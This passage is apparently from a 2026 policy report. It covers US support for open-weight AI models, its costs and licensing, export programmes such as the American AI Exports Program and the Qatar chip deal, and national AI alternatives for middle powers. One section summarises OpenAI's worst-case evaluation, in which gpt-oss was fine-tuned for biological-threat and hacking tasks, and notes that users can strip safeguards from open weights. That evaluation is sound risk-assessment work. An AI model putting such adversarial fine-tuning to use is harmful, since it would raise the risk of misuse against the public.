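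Uren agrees with the House committee's November report that American firms will keep turning to China for models until they have a good alternative at home. Microsoft (2026) and the other signatories of the industry letter defending open models argued that American leadership depends more on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector than on any single frontier model.

### The American models

Meta's Llama models were the usual starting point for developers in 2024. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Chinese open models overtook American ones in performance in December 2024 and in total downloads in the summer of 2025. American developers have released several substantial models since then. Most of them use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them cheaper to run. The table lists the number of parameters used per token as "active".

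| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 117 billion (5.1 billion active); 21 billion (3.6 billion active) | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | 7 billion; 32 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | March 2026 | 120 billion (12 billion active) | Nvidia's own, commercial use allowed |
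| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | 816 billion (42 billion active) | Meta's own, with "limited commercial terms" |

The Allen Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its training data and code along with the weights, so researchers can study how a model came to behave as it does. Its models are much smaller than the leading Chinese ones.

Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, two months after a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta ranks the model first only among American open-weight models, so Kimi K3, which has more than three times as many parameters, could still be better.

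*A powerful new model from startup Reflection* (Olson, 2026) reported in early October that the Nvidia-backed company was preparing a powerful open-weight model. Amazon has since unveiled its first open-weight model, according to *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (UA.News). Nvidia plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027 and says it will generate text up to five times faster, but *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Tom's Hardware) notes that outsiders cannot check that yet.

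### Government support so far

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the government should create a supportive environment for open models and let each developer decide whether to publish its models. It recommended giving start-ups and academics better access to computing, but had no budget of its own.

In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute over five years, including $75 million from the foundation. The foundation also leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time, data and models from agencies and companies.

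In early September 2026 Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill would promote the use of American open models in domestic and foreign trade. It would also require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a hostile commentary in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. These measures might bring American models more customers, but they would not fund training.

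CEPA writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly considering ways to encourage American laboratories to release open-weight models. It also reports that the government's framework for reviewing models before release applies only to closed ones. This spares open-weight developers a delay, but it means their models skip the review even though nobody can withdraw them after release.

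### What a leading open model costs

The best-known request for more support comes from the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert started in August 2025. Its founding essay, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, asked for at least one American laboratory with more than 10,000 leading-edge GPUs (the chips that train AI models) to work on open models. The project later asked for multiple such laboratories. The essay envisaged teams of fifty to a few hundred people building models of 200 to 600 billion parameters or more, with results within 6 to 12 months. It said NAIRR could not achieve this because the programme spreads computing across many projects. Lambert estimated that access to 10,000 GPUs would cost at least $100 million, according to a newspaper report quoted on Slashdot.

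A rough calculation shows what such a cluster could do. ChinaTalk put the largest Chinese training runs at about a fifth of 10^26 operations, or 2 × 10^25. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. With 10,000 of them, the run would take

2 × 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^7 ÷ 10 = 5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 58 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the bill would be about $28 million. A run of 10^26 operations on the same cluster would take about 290 days and cost about $140 million. The cluster that ATOM asked for could therefore train a model on the scale of China's largest in two months, but it would be slow for anything much bigger.

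Published estimates for older models are higher. Taboga cites Stanford's AI Index, which estimated that computing cost about $79 million for GPT-4 and about $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B. Both kinds of estimate leave out much of the expense, such as salaries, data and failed experiments. DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $5.6 million for its V3 model also excluded earlier research.

The Allen Institute's grant averages about $30 million a year, of which the government pays $15 million. That would roughly cover one final training run a year on the scale of China's largest, with nothing left for staff or experiments. The grant is generous for research, but it does not make the institute a well-resourced competitor to Moonshot or Alibaba.

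Some private companies have enough money. In November Nvidia reported commitments of more than $100 billion over five years for its own data-centre and cloud capacity, and expected a growing share to support training open models, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. Half a percent of an average year's spending would pay for Lambert's 10,000 GPUs. Start-ups are in a weaker position. Arcee AI spent most of its remaining cash on an open-weight model trained in 33 days. Its chief executive said almost every leading venture-capital firm had turned the company down, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

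### What else promotion needs to succeed

Money and chips produce a model, but they do not guarantee that anyone will use it. An American model also has to be nearly as good as its Chinese rivals and about as cheap, with a licence customers can accept and regular new versions. Customers must then be willing to switch.

#### Performance

To compete for users, American open-weight models have to perform nearly as well as the best Chinese ones. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models led by less in performance than in usage. They suggest that a slightly better model can win far more users because people who choose open models usually pick the best one available.

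American models have done well among models of similar size. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads after a given number of days with the tenth-highest figure among similar-sized models at the same age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads ÷ the tenth-highest downloads.

A score above 1 means a model is ahead of that benchmark. gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nemotron 3 Super scored 11.0 after 60 days. DeepSeek V3.2, which competes among the largest models, stayed below 1. The American models faced weaker competition, because many of the most downloaded models in their size class were much older. Still, developers clearly had no general objection to a good American model. The remaining weakness is at the top end, and independent comparisons of Muse Spark Open and Nemotron 4 with the best Chinese models will show whether it persists.

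#### Price

This condition is probably the easiest to meet. Once weights are public, any company with servers can sell access, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. Seven companies offered Muse Spark Open through an API on its first day. The House committee's price gap of up to 30 times is between API prices, which for closed models include whatever margin the developer can charge.

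The same competition leaves the developer with little income from its model. An analyst at Counterpoint, quoted by UA.News, said open models may bring customers to a company's cloud services and hardware, but lasting revenue was uncertain. This favours companies that sell something else, such as Nvidia with its chips and Amazon with its cloud. A start-up without another product may need outside money for each new model.

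#### Licence

OpenAI and the Allen Institute use a standard licence that company lawyers already know. Meta says its terms let "many developers" use Muse Spark Open for free, which implies that others cannot. Interconnects noted in 2025 that users had to check whether their plans complied with Llama's restrictive licence, while Qwen and other Chinese models had simpler terms. But some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate, so an American developer with a simple licence could gain an advantage at almost no cost.

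#### Steady releases

A company that builds a product on an open model wants to know that a better version will follow. According to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, one of the main reasons developers choose Chinese models is that American open releases are voluntary and irregular. Llama illustrates the risk. Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, after the release of Llama 4 in April.

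A policy of supporting American open-weight models is fragile if it relies on one company's enthusiasm. Nvidia calls open models a long-term commitment, but when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the post for 11 days in late 2026, supporters of open models questioned whether that commitment would last, according to Mint.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade to make releases more predictable. The leading laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. In return, Congress could require them to publish capable open-weight models on a schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. This would cost the Treasury little and involve the developers with the most computing power. But the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so revealing that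 they help rivals copy the laboratories' best products. The institute concedes that the range of suitable models may be narrow.

#### Customers who will switch

Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the House committee that they choose models for performance, cost, latency (how quickly a model responds) and flexibility. They could plausibly switch to an American model that matched the Chinese ones on these criteria. Some customers would prefer the American model anyway, because worries about hidden faults and insecure code have slowed the adoption of Chinese models in some sectors.

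Usage can shift quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter. Fast switching helps newcomers, but a subsidised American model could lose its users just as fast. A company that has adapted a model with its own data would switch more slowly, since it would have to repeat that work on the new model.

### What usage figures miss

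Measures of Chinese and American market share differ widely.

| Measure | American share | Chinese share | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of open models on Hugging Face to March 2026 | 723 million | 1.15 billion | Automated systems download the same file repeatedly; a company serving millions of people may download it once |
| New models adapted from open ones, February 2026 | About 26% | 70% | Versions that companies keep private |
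| Tokens on OpenRouter, week to 3 December 2026 | 19% | 73% | Models on private machines; customers who buy directly from a developer |
| AI app downloads, third quarter of 2026 | 81% | At most 19% | Business use through APIs; the difference between open and closed models |

About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for 942 million. The download totals are therefore weak evidence of who leads among large models.

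Token counts make cheap models look more commercially important than they are. Between January and November 2026, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold, but spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83%. Chinese developers clearly lead among people who download and adapt models, while American companies still dominate consumer apps. An American open-weight programme should therefore be judged by whether price-sensitive businesses and people who adapt models switch to American ones.

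### Nobody can recall the weights

If public money helps to train an open-weight model, the government shares responsibility for a release that neither it nor the developer can undo. OpenAI tried to measure the risk of such a release before it published gpt-oss, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes. The researchers assumed that an attacker would fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible, so they did the same. They trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, using web browsing, and on hacking challenges, using coding tools.

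The altered gpt-oss still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The altered model may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI based its decision to publish gpt-oss partly on these results.

The finding is now mainly of historical interest because it covers one developer's model in 2025, before models such as Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. The method remains useful because it tests the model as a determined attacker could modify it, rather than the released version, which is trained to refuse harmful requests. It can still underestimate the danger if later attackers have better training methods or more computing power.

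Supporters of promotion can answer that Kimi K3 and the GLM models are already public, so an American model of the same ability would add little risk. It might also have better default safeguards. For this reason, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. But users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models, so they mainly deter casual misuse.

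The answer weakens as promotion succeeds. If an American model is clearly better than every Chinese one, attackers have no public substitute for it, and its marginal risk is larger. A programme that aims for parity is easier to defend than one that aims for a large lead. UK AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so officials running such a programme could look at how people had misused hosted models of similar ability before paying for the release of an open-weight one.

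### A second strong developer and the race

Another objection is that a new, well-funded developer could push its competitors to take more risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

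Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the outcome is worth 1 − e to the team, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing to that rival.

Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. That gives the rival a payoff of just under s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The rival therefore holds back as long as

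s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader will choose a safety level of s = Δ/e, or full safety if the lead, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity, e. With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the safety level is 0.5. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill, and that, surprisingly, better information about one another's capabilities can increase it too.

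The effect on American policy depends on which developer the government supports. In the version above, only the gap between the first and second teams matters. Support would change that gap if it went to a company about to catch the leader, but not if it went to an open-weight developer that stays several months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Published weights could also help other teams catch up, because anyone, including laboratories in China, can build on them.

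The model leaves out much that affects real developers. It has a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas companies release new AI systems every few months and can learn from accidents. It has no regulators, lawsuits or customers who avoid unsafe products, and the teams cannot agree to slow down. It also treats safety purely as a drawback, though an open model can help outside researchers find better safety methods. The model shows how competition could make developers less careful, but it cannot predict how much one more American developer would add to that effect.

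### Conditions for public money

A government that pays for an open-weight model can attach conditions that it could not easily impose on a private release. These conditions should depend on the model's abilities. The full set would be excessive for a small research model such as Olmo 3, but a model near the frontier needs all of the following.

Before a model is released, evaluators should test both the original and a version fine-tuned for misuse, as OpenAI did in 2025. They should compare both versions with the best models that people can already download. The evaluators should not answer to the officials who fund the programme. CAISI would not meet this condition if its parent, the Commerce Department, ran the programme.

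**Security for the weights until release.** If someone steals an untested model, the thief, rather than the developer, decides whether to release it. The developer should limit which staff can copy the weights, record every access and let outsiders test its defences. It should keep these controls if the evaluators advise against publication.

A publicly funded developer should publish its full evaluation report before releasing a model's weights, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Outsiders need the evidence by then because criticism after the release cannot change the decision. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds in its own safety framework and published results in a model card, but it promised the full evaluation report only "soon".

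The government should keep the right to withhold funds by paying in stages and holding back a substantial part until the tests are complete. The final payment should depend on good testing and honest reporting, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. If the developer were paid only on publication, it would have a financial reason to play down a bad result. If a model proved dangerous, officials could let the developer offer it only through hosted access, or publish an older model that had already passed the tests.

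## Promoting American AI abroad: from the Diffusion Rule to national champions

The US government also supports American AI by helping companies sell it abroad. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration planned to ration exports of advanced AI by country. By November 2026 the Trump administration was offering foreign buyers a choice of American AI packages, with possible federal financing. The Commerce Department, which runs this programme, also issued the June order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. Foreign buyers therefore have to consider whether an American model will still be available next year.

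### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which determined how many advanced chips each could import.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Few limits |
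| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states | A general allowance of about 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027, with more for approved data-centre operators |
| Arms-embargoed | About two dozen, including China and Russia | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

The rule also put model weights on the export-control list for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies from the top tier had an exception, and officials would normally have refused other applications. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since foreigners could already download something better. It did not cover hosted access.

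On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of friendly countries by putting them in the second tier. Because the government never enforced the rule, nobody can tell whether it would have kept chips from China or driven second-tier buyers to Chinese suppliers.

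### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover five layers:

1. hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, networks and cloud services,
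2. systems for preparing and labelling data,
3. AI models,
4. security for the models and systems, and
5. applications for a particular use, such as healthcare or farming.

A foreign health ministry could thus buy a data centre, a model and a program for reading scans from one group of suppliers.

Companies apply as a consortium led by an American "anchor member". The consortium must include the largest supplier in each layer. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. A consortium may use a foreign open-weight model if a qualifying American company adapts, secures and supports it, but it may not use a model from a Chinese developer. Officials would have to decide whether this restriction also excludes an American product built on an adapted version of Kimi, a Chinese model.

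Successful applicants go on a list that American officials present to foreign governments and companies. They can also receive introductions and diplomatic support, faster review of export licences, and priority referral to federal lenders. An applicant can ask for loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance or a paid feasibility study. Each agency still applies its own lending standards, and the call for proposals does not guarantee finance or a licence.

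### The November designations

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*). The next day the Commerce Department designated 33 consortia under what it now calls the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for the administration's term "Super Intelligence".

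Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counted 19 anchor companies, several of which lead more than one consortium. They include Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and Palo Alto Networks. Salesforce confirmed its place three days later.

The national champions scheme that the Journal reported is probably the same as this one, since Hindustan Times took its list of the champions' benefits from the export programme's own website. But *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), published on 19 November, still described the national champions as companies that officials would reportedly name. The department has confirmed only the status of designated consortium, with the conditions described above.

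The call for proposals uses a similar term, "National Champion Enterprise", for a foreign company that supplies the model or most of the hardware in a package for its own country. An Indian developer could have this status in a package for India but not in one for Kenya. The arrangement might appeal to governments that want a domestic company involved, though officials will approve it only in exceptional cases.

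Consortia submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, three times as many as officials expected, according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned at the time that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for their growing work in commercial diplomacy. Under the published timetable, a complete application filed on the last day should have received an answer by about 19 September, but the first designations came almost two months later.

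A second route, for consortia formed around a particular deal, was due to open on 30 November. It requires only the layers that the deal needs, so a small company with one product would not have to find partners for the other four layers.

The government also negotiates directly with other states. On 23 November it agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. QAI alone could receive twice as many chips as the Diffusion Rule's general allowance for a middle-tier country, and newer chips are much more powerful than the H100. The comparison is inexact because the rule also offered approved operators additional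 chips.

### Two ways to keep a lead

The Diffusion Rule and the export programme rest on different ideas of how a country stays ahead.

| | Denial | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| How the lead lasts | Rivals cannot use or copy the best models | Foreigners depend on American products, whose revenue pays for the next models |
| If American models stay on sale abroad | Rivals learn from them and catch up | Foreign customers adopt them and American standards spread |
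| If the government withholds them | Rivals stay behind | Customers move to other suppliers and do not return |

Distillation makes the case for denying access stronger for AI than for many earlier exports. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) adds that a country facing a rival of similar strength has to consider relative gains. Selling a model everywhere may earn money and still be a mistake if China gains more from it than the United States does.

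Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues for diffusion. American operating systems and cloud services became standards because people everywhere used them. He expects the same of AI, since a model with more users gives its developer more feedback and attracts more complementary software. Restrictions can work for a while, but they give competitors a reason to develop alternatives, which remain after the restrictions end.

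Jamison, writing in July when Beijing was reportedly considering tight limits on its own exports, saw an opportunity for American companies. China's draft rules of October were much milder, so the opportunity is smaller than it looked.

### What adoption shows so far

The available usage figures don't separate foreign customers from American ones, so they are only a rough guide to adoption abroad. American companies dominate downloads of consumer apps, while developers mostly choose Chinese models, both on OpenRouter and as a base for building their own models.

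American hosted models were on sale in most countries throughout 2026, except for the two that Anthropic switched off in June. The app figures fit the diffusion argument, but the developer figures do not, because price-sensitive customers chose cheaper models that they could download even though American hosted models were available.

There is also little sign that customers become locked in to a model, given how quickly OpenRouter's users moved to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Data centres are harder to replace, which favours selling whole packages, but a data centre full of American chips can still run Kimi K3. The announced terms of the Qatar deal do not mention which models the chips must run.

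The evidence for the denial argument is also mixed. Chinese developers narrowed the gap while American companies were selling access to hosted models, and Anthropic accused several of them of copying Claude, as supporters of denial would expect. But Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Jamison cites reports that a Chinese model possibly equal to Mythos in cybersecurity was trained on Chinese-made chips. If the reports are right, the restrictions were not enough to hold that developer back.

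The June order, which lasted only eighteen days, is the closest thing to a test of withholding a leading model from the whole world. The American laboratories' share of OpenRouter traffic fell steeply between January and July, but the order covered only a small part of that period, and cheap Chinese models are a better explanation for the fall.

The evidence supports using restriction and promotion for different purposes. Withholding a dangerous capability from a hostile government for some months can be worthwhile even if it never affects market share. Restricting an ordinary coding assistant achieves little, because foreign customers can find another. Jamison himself accepts denial where a capability has clear military uses or the customer is an adversarial government. The companies' bans on accounts used for copying are also consistent with this division, because they don't affect honest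 foreign customers.

### A product that a government can switch off

A simple calculation shows how a threat of restriction affects a foreign buyer. Suppose that a bank gains *v* a year from an American model and *w* from the best alternative. In any year there is a probability *p* that Washington cuts off access, which would cost the bank *L*. The American model is the better choice only if

*v* − *pL* > *w*, or *p* < (*v* − *w*)/*L*.

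With invented values of $10 million for *v*, $8 million for *w* and $15 million for *L*, the bank should buy the American model only if it thinks the yearly risk of a cut-off is below about 13%. If having enough notice to move its work in an orderly way reduced the cost of a cut-off to $3 million, the bank could accept a yearly risk of up to 67%.

Notice periods and backup models reduce *L*, and legal limits on the government's power reduce *p*. Better Chinese models raise *w*, so buyers will tolerate less political risk as the American lead shrinks. Chicago Policy Review also argues that Washington has leverage only while American models are far enough ahead to make access worth having.

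Many customers probably lost little in June, because Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 running. But a ministry may be planning to use the system for ten years, and it cannot be sure that the next order will exempt the older models.

The export programme does little about this. Its benefits help a consortium win a sale and obtain a licence, but none commits the government to keeping the model available after the buyer has paid. Federal loans could even increase the buyer's exposure, since it would still owe money for the data centre after losing the model. Ordinary political risk insurance protects American investors against foreign governments, but insurance that compensated foreign buyers for an American shutdown would be more useful.

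### Guarantees for buyers

Chicago Policy Review proposes an allied-access framework that would set the criteria for the level of capability a country gets, the conditions under which Washington may restrict it, and protections against abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies with better access would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfer.

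The simplest protection would be for Washington to promise notice, say 90 days, before any restriction that is not an emergency. But officials treated the situation in June as an emergency, so the emergency exception would need its own limits, such as an early expiry date and continued access to an older model.

A provider can promise in its contracts that, if an export order shuts off a model, it will have an approved older model ready, refund unused fees, return the customer's data and help the customer move to another supplier. It cannot lawfully promise to defy the order. These terms reduce the harm from a shutdown and need no action by Congress. Large customers can negotiate for them, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard contract.

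Trusted-partner status would let approved foreign organisations keep access during a wider restriction. The government approved American users of Mythos 5 by name in June, and it could draw up a similar list of allied hospitals, utilities and testing bodies in advance. It would need to publish the criteria and let organisations challenge the loss of their status. Otherwise, the status would depend on relations between leaders, as Britain found when Trump refused it an exemption.

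A buyer might prefer to hold the model's weights on its own servers, where Washington could not switch the model off remotely. Developers will rarely agree to this for their best closed models, because the weights could be stolen. The arrangement suits open-weight models much better.

### Weaker or later versions for allies

Even with guarantees, allies may not get the same models as Americans. Chicago Policy Review expects the United States to keep its most powerful systems for itself, as it has with some of its best weapons, and give allies versions that are delayed, monitored or limited. A provider can also keep changing a hosted model and who may use it, whereas an aircraft stays largely the same after delivery.

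Events so far support part of this forecast. American organisations regained Mythos 5 before Anthropic's foreign partners did. But Fable 5 came back for everyone at the same time, and Glasswing already had foreign members. American and foreign users have had unequal access mainly to the riskiest cyber abilities, and for weeks rather than years.

Some difference between what American and foreign buyers receive is reasonable if officials can check an American power company more easily than a foreign one. It becomes a problem when the buyer does not know about it. A foreign hospital that tests one version and then receives a weaker one may rely on answers that nobody has checked. Providers should label each version, publish how its abilities differ and announce changes before they take effect. Allied testing bodies could then verify what their countries are buying.

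Countries also differ in bargaining power. The Netherlands has the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan manufactures the chips, and the Gulf states have capital and energy. Countries with nothing comparable to offer may accept the terms or try to build their own alternatives.

### Favouritism and diversion

The rules for choosing consortia give officials a lot of discretion. The rules set no fixed scoring formula, and officials can weigh each consideration differently from one proposal to the next. Some flexibility is sensible, because a package for a foreign army raises different questions from one for schools. The number of designations is not capped, so officials need not reject one company to favour another. But the call for proposals offers rejected applicants only a notice and the chance to resubmit. It does not provide for written reasons or an independent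 appeal.

Officials could also show favouritism after designation, when they decide which packages to recommend to a foreign minister or send to a lender first. The department should publish the deals it supports, the finance each receives and the time each licence takes. Competitors and Congress could then ask for an explanation if one anchor company's licences were always approved fastest. The call does not exempt consortia from antitrust law, a useful safeguard when large rivals sell together.

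The Commerce Department also has conflicting duties, because it promotes exports, licenses them and can order a model offline. Officials who have helped sell a system may hesitate to restrict it, and a company may fear losing diplomatic support if it resists a request. Equity investment would make this worse, because the government would profit from a company whose models it may have to restrict. At the least, the staff who promote packages should have no say over licences or emergency orders.

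The other danger is diversion, in which chips or computing time sold to an approved buyer end up with a prohibited one. In the same week as the 33 designations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-headquartered companies that file reports.

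Chips also need a licence if they are going to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Holland & Knight put the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100 chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a cluster of that size would take more than two years to complete a training run as large as China's biggest. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover serious attempts to train a frontier model at one site. Linked data centres count as one, and exporters must obtain information about a centre's customers and who owns those customers.

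The Qatar deal requires controls on physical access, remote access and customers' identities, and BIS is to monitor compliance. To do that well, inspectors would have to count the chips on site, compare customers' declared work with their actual computing use, and trace the owners of the largest accounts. Hindustan Times reported that critics already accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department of leaving loopholes open to Chinese buyers. Publishing the number of inspections and violations for each country would let Congress judge whether enforcement is keeping up with sales.

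## Countries without a frontier developer: building a national alternative

A country that doubts Washington's assurances can try to do without American models. How feasible this is depends on whether it wants to train its own model or only run one (inference). Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to training at the frontier independently. But even states that start with almost nothing can run a capable model on machines they control, which Woodward and Rogoyski call inference sovereignty.

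If a foreign government cuts off access to a hosted model, being able to run a model matters more than having trained one. A country with a model's weights and enough servers can keep its ministries and power companies working, regardless of who trained the model. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough prices for what such a country could buy.

| What the country controls | What it pays for | Rough cost |
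|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic servers running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A national model | Fine-tuning an open-weight model for local languages and priority fields | Under $10 million per model |
| Evaluation and skills | People who can test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
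| Data and law | Authority over sensitive data and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work |

A country that has a model's weights also needs servers to run it. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, and a government with many users would need several such groups.

### What it costs to keep up

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. On that trend, a run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which they treat as the normal unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs about 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

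Suppose a government budgets enough each year to pay for one frontier training run at today's price. If the price rises by a factor of *g* each year, after *t* years the same annual budget pays for only 1/*g*^*t* of a run.

| Yearly growth in cost | Share of a run after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 2.4 times | 42% | 17% |
| 3.5 times | 29% | 8% |

The government would need 4 to 12 times its original budget to afford a full training run in the second year. A country whose parliament approves a large sum only once may therefore get one competitive model and then fall behind.

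The country still gets better models for its money, because training a model of any given ability becomes cheaper over time. Better methods alone halve the computing needed about every eight months, so in two years, training a model as good as today's best would take about an eighth of the computing it takes now.

This makes it possible to estimate the delay in months. Halving every eight months makes each dollar about 2.8 times as effective every year. The leading developers get the same gain and also spend *g* times as much. After *t* years, the fixed budget therefore buys what the leaders had in year *s*, where

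2.8^*t* = (2.8*g*)^*s*, or *s* = *t* × ln 2.8 ÷ ln(2.8*g*).

After two years, *s* is about 1.2 if costs double annually and 0.9 if they grow 3.5 times a year. The country would be 10 to 13 months behind, although it could afford only 8 to 25% of a current frontier run. This estimate is optimistic in assuming that the country starts level with the leaders and knows their methods. Cheaper chips would shorten the delay, and Woodward and Rogoyski think that growth in frontier computing may be slowing as power and capital run short.

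*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that how much a country loses by using last year's model depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. The country loses little if both are small, but if both are large, last year's model is a poor substitute and Washington also has the strongest reasons to restrict the best ones.

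### Four programmes and their distance from the frontier

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a rough common measure. In August 2026 the best South Korean model scored 47, which was 16 points behind the world leader, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. Only American, Chinese and Korean models had passed 40.

| Country | Money and hardware | Models | Position on the index |
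|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, a private company, raised €3 billion in September 2026 and trained its latest model on 3,800 Nvidia chips | Mistral Large 4, weights published 29 October 2026 | First among Western open-weight models but behind Chinese ones, by Mistral's account |
| South Korea | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the current competition; 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) proposed for a new project in 2027 | Four competition models, evaluated in August 2026 | 31 to 47, against about 63 for the leader |
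| India | Government support for domestic models; a supercomputer with Emirati finance and American chips | Sarvam's models for Indian languages, used in health and education | No higher than 40 in August |
| Britain | £2 billion to expand public computing by 2030; £500 million for domestic firms | An open-weight national model, due in late 2026 | No national model to score in August |

#### South Korea

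South Korea began its competition in June 2025 and wanted models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). On the August index, that target would be about 60. The start-up Motif Technologies came closest with 47, or 75% of the leader's score. These percentages are only a guide, since a model with half the points does not have half the ability.

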